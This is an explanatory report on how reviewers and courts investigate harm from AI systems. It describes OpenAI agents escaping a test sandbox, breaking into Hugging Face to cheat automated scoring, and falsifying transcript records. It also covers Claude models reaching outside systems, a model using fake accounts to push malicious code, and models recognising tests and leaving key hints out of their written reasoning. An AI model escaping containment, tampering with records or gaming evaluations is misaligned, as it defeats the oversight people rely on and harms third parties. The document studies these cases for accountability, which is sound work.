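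Mentions of goblins were easy to count, and most of them were in one place. Sycophancy and poor judgement about disabled people's care are much harder to measure. GPT-5.5 still had the goblin habit after OpenAI found the faulty reward, because its training had already begun. After a more serious incident, a reviewer should ask which other models had the same training.

### The Hugging Face investigation

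In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations that followed are among the most detailed published on an AI incident.

Records that Hugging Face and OpenAI had kept separately convincingly linked an intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion, but the company had only its own evidence and did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI got an alert about its own systems on 19 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials the next day among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an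 OpenAI server, and an account on an outside service that OpenAI was investigating too.

OpenAI then had to stop the agents as well as study them. It removed the administrator accounts they had created and wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew they had compromised. Reinstalling a machine erases the evidence on it unless someone copies that evidence first. By late July OpenAI (2026) had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. These precautions were sensible, but they prevented outside investigators from running the model again. Because OpenAI did not delete the model, a later investigation could in principle still use it.

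The outside investigators were two people from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents left for one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

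The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents broke in. Early reports, such as one in The Decoder, said they wanted to steal the test's answers. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

The investigators spent much of their effort checking how good the evidence was. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. From this, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board.

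OpenAI found the investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later, much larger set led the investigators to revise their report substantially. For example, they learned that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent. The smaller set could mislead them without anyone hiding anything.

The agents under investigation had also been trying to falsify the evidence, and a chain of custody that begins when investigators collect evidence does not protect against earlier changes. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had at least once made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran it. METR thought significant tampering was unlikely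 but could not rule it out.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and its analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They found no case of it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. Without it, they could not have covered nearly as much in six days.

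METR's evidence is strongest on what Ezell and colleagues call context and decisions. About 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible, by its designers' estimate, and this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined it anyway. The investigation's agreed scope did not include how training had produced this behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This is a plausible system factor, but METR did not test it.

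OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where stated in the report. METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

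Perhaps the most important human decision came before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI disclosed this in its report. The outside investigators did not assess the decision because they had agreed not to review the company's safeguards.

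## Can a reviewer find out why an opaque model acted as it did?

The outside investigators at OpenAI could describe what the agents did to Hugging Face, and they found good evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve. They could not explain how the billions of numbers in the model produced that behaviour. This does not rule out a proper investigation, because "why did it do that?" can be at least four different questions.

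1. What happened? The council's software recommended 14 hours of care a week, and a caseworker approved the figure.
2. Which input or component made the difference? Perhaps the software read an out-of-date assessment and would have recommended far more hours without it.
3. What mechanism inside the model produced the output? An answer would trace how the model's arithmetic turned the woman's file into the number 14.
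4. Who is responsible? Somebody left the old assessment in the file, and somebody decided how many recommendations a caseworker should check each day.

A model's complexity mostly makes it hard to learn how the model produced its output, while secrecy or a lack of expertise can obstruct a reviewer's other questions too. Even if nobody understands the model, good records can show what happened, and experiments can often show which factors changed the outcome. Medicine has long relied on this kind of evidence, since a trial can show that a drug prevents strokes before anyone knows how. Experiments on a model can't settle who is responsible, because responsibility depends on people's duties as well as on causes.

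Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models could not have reached those systems without that connection, so Anthropic could identify a decisive component without looking inside a model. But the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, which it found only while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

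Anthropic was less precise about the models' part in this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. These are useful descriptions of how the models behaved, but they do not identify a mechanism.

### Running the event again

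Replay, which means running the same model version again on recorded inputs, is the most direct way to find out what made the difference. Suppose the council's supplier had kept the spring model and all the inputs it received about the woman. A reviewer suspects that the difference came from a four-year-old assessment describing her as able to walk unaided. The reviewer decides in advance to count any recommendation below 20 hours as harmful, then runs the software 100 times with the assessment in the file and 100 times without it, keeping everything else the same.

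All the numbers in this test are invented. With the assessment, 40 of the 100 runs are harmful. Without it, 2 of the 100 are. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of runs in each group, the difference and its 95% interval are

p₁ − p₂ = 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38

0.38 ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n] = 0.38 ± 0.10

The assessment therefore raises the rate of harmful recommendations by 38 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 28 to 48. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. This is strong evidence about how this version of the software treats this file, but weaker evidence about other residents, whose files the reviewer has not yet tested. Deleting a document also makes the file shorter and removes everything else the document said, so the reviewer should repeat the test with a current assessment in place of the old one.

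The result also helps explain the single recommendation of 14 hours. Without the old assessment, about 2 runs in 100 are harmful, so at most about 2 of the 40 harmful runs with it would have been harmful anyway. The chance that the assessment caused that recommendation is therefore at least 95%. Because this figure depends on a count of 2, a more cautious range is about 80% to 99%. Even 80% is well above "more likely than not", whereas the invented study of thousands of residents gave only a one-in-three chance that the software had caused any particular fall.

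That conclusion holds only if the software read the assessment on the day and the replay uses the original model, instructions and settings. It also concerns only the recommendation. Running the software again cannot show whether the woman would have survived with more hours of care.

These figures also mean that a few reruns would prove little. Even with the old assessment in the file, the model would give five sensible answers in a row about 8% of the time. Rare failures are much harder to reproduce. If a model does harm once in 10,000 runs, a reviewer needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

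More than one factor can change the outcome. Suppose the reviewer also tests the system prompt, which an employee of the supplier had changed to ask for the fewest hours that are safe. The numbers are again invented.

| Harmful runs out of 100 | Prompt asks for the fewest safe hours | Prompt asks for the hours she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Old assessment in the file | 40 | 3 |
| Old assessment removed | 2 | 1 |

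Removing either the old assessment in the council's file or the new instruction in the supplier's prompt would have prevented nearly all the harmful runs, so each party could truthfully say that the other's text made the difference. Splitting the blame by percentages would be a mistake, because each cause accounts for more than 90% of the harm. The reviewer would have to ask who was supposed to keep the files current and who approved the new instruction.

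Companies already run replays on a large scale to forecast a new model's general behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, a 2026 digest of research, describes how OpenAI took about 1.3 million real conversations, removed the old model's replies and had a new model answer instead. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, although the worst errors were about tenfold. The method could not detect behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. These results show that recorded inputs are valuable, but they are only indirect evidence that replay works after an accident.

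A model is also less likely to recognise recorded inputs as a test. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the replayed conversations to be tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but nearly 100% of the tasks in some standard benchmarks. Recognising a test can greatly affect the results. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of a set of safety tests, but in roughly 8% after researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

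A similar problem affects the investigation of Claude Mythos 5, which used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training, or the models could have known they were being evaluated. Repeating the test would not settle this, since both explanations predict good behaviour in a test.

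### Explaining a decision through its inputs

To use replay, a reviewer has to suspect a particular input. Two older families of methods search for the important inputs instead, and neither requires understanding how the model works internally.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed "counterfactual explanations" in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Such an explanation gives the smallest change to a person's details that would have produced a different result. In their example, someone with an income of £30,000 learns that they would have got a loan with £45,000. A computer can look for such a change by choosing the altered details, x′, that minimise

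λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real file, f(x′) is the system's output for the altered file, y′ is the output the person wanted, d measures how much the file has changed, and λ sets how closely the output must match. For the woman, the search might find that the software would have recommended 32 hours if the file had said she needed help to walk. Her brother could understand that immediately and check whether she did need help.

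Many different counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and some are unhelpful. The supplier could truthfully say that she would have got 32 hours if she had been 15 years older, which reveals nothing about the bad assessment. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals, but the company would usually choose them. The method also works best on a form with a few boxes. With a language model, it is hard to define the smallest change to a 40-page medical file, and the output varies between runs, so the reviewer has to go back to comparing rates. Counterfactuals are most useful for suggesting possible causes, which replay can then test.

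Feature attribution divides credit for an output among the inputs. A popular version uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to share winnings among players. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the software always gives the same answer to the same file and only two facts about the woman matter.

| Facts in the file | Recommended hours |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30 |
| The old assessment only | 20 |
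| A brother living nearby only | 28 |
| Both | 14 |

Adding the assessment first lowers the figure by 10 hours, and adding it after the brother lowers it by 14. The average, 12 hours, is the assessment's Shapley value. The same calculation gives the brother 4 hours, and together they account for the whole drop from 30 to 14.

These numbers are less objective than they look, because the reviewer had to decide what input the software should receive when a fact is missing, and another choice might change the result. Attribution can also be manipulated. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built programs that discriminated by race on real data but not on the artificial inputs that two popular attribution methods generate. The explanations then often pointed to irrelevant features. A company under investigation has a reason to do something similar, so a reviewer should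 run the method on the version of the software that records link to the harm, rather than rely on the company's chart. Even an accurate chart showing that the assessment reduced her hours by 12 would not show that the assessment was four years old.

### Tracing an output to the training data

Sometimes the fault comes from what the model learned. If the supplier trained the council's software on awards from years of tight budgets, it may have learned to recommend too little for everyone. The ideal test would compare two models, one trained with the suspect examples and one without them. The difference in their recommendations would be the influence of those examples.

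Retraining a large model to test each suspect example would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the result from how each example would have shifted the model's weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), and found that influence was usually spread over many examples. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to be able to trace the 14 hours to one past resident, and may learn more by testing whole groups of examples, such as every award made in the lean years.

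Deliberate poisoning may be easier to find because the planted examples are meant to have a strong effect. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that attackers may design poisoned data to resist attribution. They also mention comparing a suspect model's weights with those of a known good version, which could reveal that somebody had replaced or altered the model. The provider could also repeat only the fine-tuning, with and without the suspect data. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the work of the original training, so cost would be a poor reason to refuse.

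### How far to trust written reasoning

An experiment from 2025 suggests that reviewers should be cautious about treating a model's written reasoning as the reason it acted. If the council's software had written out its reasoning, including "she walks unaided, so evening visits are unnecessary", that might not have been the actual reason for its decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. Some hints attributed the answer to a professor, and others placed it in hidden data attached to the question. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended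 to be longer, so greater detail was not a sign of honesty.

The experiment used exam questions, where a model can exploit a hint without writing much down. For harder tasks a model may need to write out its intermediate steps, which would make them better evidence of how it reached its answer. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises an Anthropic study in which researchers disabled some of a model's internal concepts while it did mathematics. Its answers worsened far less when it could write out its working, which suggests that it relied partly on the written steps.

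This advantage may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A reviewer should take seriously a trace that mentions the old assessment, because it gives them something specific to test, but a trace that omits it is only weak evidence that the assessment had no effect. Chen and colleagues could tell that the reasoning was incomplete only because they had already shown that adding the hint changed the answer. Reviewers can likewise use replay to test whether the old assessment changed what the model did.

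### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which are gone moments later. But a reviewer who has the exact model and the complete text, including the model's own answer, can feed that text through again and recover almost the same activations. Randomness matters little here because the text is already fixed. To examine a model's activations after an accident, a reviewer therefore needs its weights as well as the records required for a replay.

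For years, the field of interpretability mainly aimed to break a model down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. By late 2026, two of its leading teams no longer had this as their main goal. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate why Claude and other systems have misbehaved.

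Google DeepMind, whose team changed course a year earlier, describes the obstacles in more detail. A network may spread many concepts over the same neurons, the small units that do its calculations. Researchers have trained second models to separate those concepts, but these only approximate the original, and their errors show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate. Agents are even harder to interpret because they act over many steps and use outside tools.

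Researchers at Goodfire are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activity are treated separately. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict their activity. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This impressive result may revive the older ambition, but knowing what most neurons do is still far from knowing why thousands of them together produced "14 hours" instead of "30".

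Researchers have made more practical progress on translating activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly trained two copies of a model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information.

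Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested the model recognised a test in more than 5% of cases, compared with a false-alarm rate of about 4% in ordinary use. In 7 of those 10, the model had never written that it suspected a test. The method also pointed researchers to badly formatted training data, which helped explain why Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. A reviewer would want this kind of lead when investigating a model's behaviour.

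But the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and a close match between the original and rebuilt numbers does not guarantee that every word is true. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, general themes and claims that recur are more reliable than specifics. If a description of the council's model included "patient can walk, assessed by Dr Harris in 2022", the reviewer might reasonably investigate mobility but should not try to find Dr Harris.

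The "Jacobian lens", another Anthropic method, estimates which words a pattern of internal activity makes a model more likely to produce later. Researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Using the lens, they found "spider" inside the model, although the word was not in the question. When they swapped the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps redirected between 54% and 70% of answers. A swap is better evidence than a description alone because it shows that the concept affected the answer.

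Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that finds these intermediate concepts more reliably. Both versions read out single words or fragments, so they may miss a complicated idea. The original lens's developers also accept that a model might perform well-practised bad behaviour without using the concepts the lens can read. The council's software might be an example, since it makes the same kind of recommendation thousands of times a month.

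Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A reviewer should require at least that much reliability before relying on them to blame anyone. The tools are most convincing when they suggest a cause that the reviewer can confirm by changing an input or an internal pattern and rerunning the model.

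### Should such decisions depend on an opaque model at all?

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand from the start, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be a simpler model that could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong for some people. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and perhaps nobody knows which one.

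Rudin also argues that understandable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record, she finds that the difference in accuracy is often small or absent. Her best-known example is a short set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as the commercial program COMPAS.

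A judge can see at once what those rules do, and may well object to them. A defendant can show when the court has counted an offence twice. If the council had used a points table for care hours, the brother could have found "walks unaided: minus 12 hours" and pointed out the mistake, perhaps before his sister fell. Rudin's argument seems hard to answer for the kind of decision she has in mind.

The case for using understandable models applies less easily to images and ordinary language, where the most capable models are opaque. Google DeepMind reports some progress on models that are understandable by design, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced systems. A general-purpose assistant also has no fixed list of inputs. It may summarise a medical file and then book a nurse, and nobody could write a points table for everything it might do. In medicine,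 a much more accurate opaque model could save more lives than an understandable one.

A company that relies on this reply should still have to show that the gain is real. Rudin suggests that anyone introducing an opaque model for important decisions should at least report how well an understandable one performs. The council's supplier could do this fairly easily by testing a points table on the same past cases.

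Many organisations could also use an opaque model for only part of the job. The council might let a language model find the relevant facts in a 40-page medical file, have a caseworker confirm them, and calculate the hours from a published table. The model could still misread the file, but the caseworker could catch the error by checking the page it came from. However, a caseworker with sixty files a day would have about eight minutes for each. A simple formula can also be unfair, as Idaho's flawed and secret Medicaid formula showed.

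## What happens in court when the evidence is a trade secret?

If a company won't share its records, an injured person can sue and ask a judge to order the company to hand them over. Cen and colleagues studied how such requests turned out in 13 lawsuits, or groups of related lawsuits, over AI and older automated systems. They began with well-known cases, a legal casebook and news reports, followed citations from one case to another, and searched court files with AI research tools. For each case they recorded what evidence the claimants wanted, what they obtained and how the other side resisted. Because they chose prominent cases, their study is more useful for learning how claimants fail to get evidence than how often they fail.

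### The usual objections

Eight objections came up repeatedly.

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A description of the method is enough | Prosecutors offered articles and manuals about a DNA program instead of its source code |
| The developer has already tested the system | Courts relied on studies by the DNA program's own developer |
| A person made the decision | The insurer State Farm said its employees used their own judgement on each claim |
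| The information is a trade secret | Meta withheld the mix of data it had used to train its Llama 2 model |
| Disclosure would invade other people's privacy | OpenAI resisted handing over ChatGPT users' conversations |
| It would cost too much | A Michigan agency put the cost of checking contractors' emails for legally privileged material at $1.5 million |
| Another form of access will do | OpenAI let newspapers search its training data only on machines it controlled |
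| There was no duty to keep the records | OpenAI and the newspapers disputed whether it had to keep chats that users had deleted |

Each objection can be fair on its own. Together they can create the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues call the privatization of proof.

They trace it to seven things that companies usually have and claimants lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the tools for running and testing AI). Public debate has mostly been about models and data. But even if the council's supplier had kept the spring model and a judge gave the brother a copy, he would still need powerful chips, the software around the model and an independent expert. However, one kind of access can often replace another. Good documents and a chance to run test cases may reveal as much as source code would, at less risk to the company.

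### Is a description enough?

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending, rated him high risk, and the judge saw its scores before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how the program calculated them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because he could check his scores and the facts about him that went into them, and because studies in other states had found the program reasonably accurate.

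The court did require future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin. Such a warning is of limited use to a defendant because it alerts the judge to a possible problem without giving anyone a way to check whether the problem is real.

Courts have also disagreed about TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. In the *Chubbs* case, a California trial judge ordered disclosure of its source code, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2015, reasoning that the defence's expert already understood the method and could read patents and published articles about it. But understanding the method is not enough to tell whether the programmers implemented it correctly.

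In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a state appeal court held that an independent expert could examine TrueAllele's code before a hearing on whether the jury should see the program's results, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The court noted that the developer or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies. The program's inventor, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers.

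Pickett's lawyers could also point to a flaw in another DNA program, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). In 2016 a federal judge in a different case had ordered disclosure of its code. The code showed that the program silently left some DNA locations out of its calculation, which could overstate the evidence against a suspect and which the published description of the method had not mentioned. The judge's protective order limited who could see the code and what they could do with it until 2017, when the judge lifted the order at ProPublica's request. Defendants elsewhere could then learn from the code.

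The prosecution disputed this lesson when it asked the New Jersey court to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics, TrueAllele's developer, the prosecution argued that testing, rather than reading source code, had uncovered the problems in FST and in STRmix, a separate DNA program. STRmix (2021) also published corrections to what some of Pickett's supporters had told the court about its program. Cen and colleagues confuse FST and STRmix in their appendix, so the appendix is a poor guide to which program had which fault. If the prosecution is right, outsiders may learn more from testing a program than from reading its code. But testing also requires access to the program, and at the time TrueAllele's developer and law enforcement had done almost all the testing of it.

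Courts sided with the developer in 21 of the 24 disputes over TrueAllele that Cen and colleagues counted. More than fifty criminal proceedings have included hearings on the program. The legal standard for scientific evidence made little difference. Courts sided with the developer in 12 of 13 cases under the *Frye* standard, which asks whether experts generally accept a method, and in three of four under *Daubert*, which also considers whether anyone can test it.

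The 21 refusals are weaker evidence than they seem that defendants don't need the code. Courts often relied on earlier decisions, which had relied on the same developer's studies, and the New Jersey judges called this body of rulings a "house of cards". The three disclosure orders are fairly recent, and in each case the defence cited errors that outsiders had found in similar software. A defendant's chance of getting the code may therefore depend on whether someone else has already won access to a similar program.

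### Who made the decision?

A company can also avoid a dispute about secrecy by arguing that its software is irrelevant because a person made the decision. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and families are suing UnitedHealth, a US insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer used it to cut off payment for care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth says the program was only a guide and that doctors decided. The plaintiffs reply that the company set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined employees who departed from the prediction.

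They also allege an error rate of about 90%. That figure comes from denials that were overturned on appeal, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate could be far lower, but nobody can work it out from the appeals alone.

Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth, but the judge allowed the breach of contract claims because the company's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the program had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. That limit would have let the court judge the program's role without looking at how it worked across thousands of patients. A magistrate judge refused the request in September 2025.

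In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted much of the plaintiffs' request in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth had to produce documents on how nH Predict works, why the company developed it, how staff used it and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. It also had to produce records of employees' incentives, projected savings and the work of its internal AI review board.

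The court refused access to the program's source code, rules, underlying data and medical guidelines because it thought they were irrelevant to a claim about a broken promise over who would decide. It did not find that they were trade secrets. A claim that the program was badly designed might have justified access. The legal claim a victim chooses can therefore determine which parts of a system the court lets them see.

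The original complaint against UnitedHealth dates from November 2023. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the company had to deliver tens of thousands of documents by that date. The case was still going in August, when the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline for doing so (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

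The same objection succeeded completely in Canada. Immigration officers there use Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that gathers facts about visa applicants and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), applicants argued that Chinook constrained officers' judgement. The court accepted the government's view that Chinook only displayed information, so it saw no need for the spreadsheets. The government had already deleted them, as it did every day. The judge said this "may not reflect best practice" but ordered no change.

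In another case, Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The applicants' records are on Workday's servers, but Workday says they belong to the employers, and the employers have told Mobley's lawyers to ask Workday. When the lawyers asked for data from tests for bias, Workday replied that it had none because its tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The court accepted this, although a Workday fact sheet described statistical tests for bias. If courts accept such answers without checking, companies have a reason not to test.

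### What happens after a court orders disclosure

A claimant who defeats a trade secret claim may still wait a long time for useful evidence. In October 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud. For almost two years no person took part in its decisions. If claimants did not answer an online questionnaire within ten days, or chose certain answers, the system found that they had committed fraud. It could then impose penalties of up to four times the benefits they had received and take money from their wages. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud.

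Four people sued the contractors behind MiDAS. To resist disclosure, the contractors said its decision rules were trade secrets, and the state agency cited claimants' privacy. The court rejected both arguments, but the agency went eight months without producing files it owed. It proposed to print claimants' records screen by screen and scan the pages, although the contractors' lawyers said a single database query could extract them. Somebody had deleted several contractors' mailboxes, some after a duty to preserve them had begun. The judge also excluded the plaintiffs' expert on algorithms because their lawyers had not followed the rules for disclosing expert evidence. The four settled in 2023 for $180,000. The most important figure, 93%, came from a public auditor who could examine thousands of cases, not from the lawsuit.

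Claimants also cannot request records they do not know about. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of pirated books to train Llama. They discovered one internal database only because another document linked to it. The database showed that Meta had approved data from piracy sites, but by the time they found it, the judge had ruled for Meta on whether the training was lawful.

Even full access to the code may not be enough. In Houston, Texas, teachers challenged a secret program that scored them on their pupils' test results. Their expert saw part of the source code under a protective order but could not reproduce the scores, because each depended on results from across the state. In 2017 the judge declined to order further disclosure. He reasoned that if a public body makes important decisions with secret algorithms that people cannot challenge, the remedy is to stop it using them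 while keeping the trade secrets protected. The school district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify. Stopping the use of an algorithm protects people from future decisions, but it would not help the brother, who needs to know what has already happened.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The largest dispute over AI evidence so far concerns copyright rather than injury. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their products, and other newspapers brought similar claims. People injured by AI systems may one day need the kinds of records sought in this dispute, so the court's decisions on access could matter to them.

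OpenAI first offered the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of work, the lawyers lost their programs and results on one of the machines. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI said the newspapers had mishandled the system. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and file names it was no longer reliable for tracing articles. The two sides later agreed on searches for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. These searches could miss a paraphrase on another website.

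The newspapers also wanted users' conversations, to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting them, despite the company's privacy objections. The general duty to save new conversations ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep the ones it had already saved. Wang then ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

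In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of these 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. The objection raises a serious privacy concern but is weaker on relevance, because calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles also requires counting the conversations in which it does not. Wang concluded that removing identities and imposing a protective order sufficiently protected users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A district judge rejected OpenAI's objections in January 2026, as Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

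In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The earlier logs matter because later ones would probably understate how much the unfiltered system copied. Someone harmed by a chatbot would face the same problem if the company kept only conversations from after it had fixed the fault.

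The newspapers asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI had spent two years misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and logs, and that an employee's testimony had exposed this (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on disclosure (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). If the newspapers are right, the court spent much of that time looking for ways around a search limitation that did not exist. A judge without an independent technical adviser would find such a misrepresentation hard to detect.

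Ordinary messages between staff may be as useful as the technical records. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT wrote in one message that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". Substitution matters because the newspapers have to counter OpenAI's defence that training on their articles is fair use. The court had not ruled on that defence by 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

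### Lawsuits over deaths

When someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the family may already have the most important record. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations.

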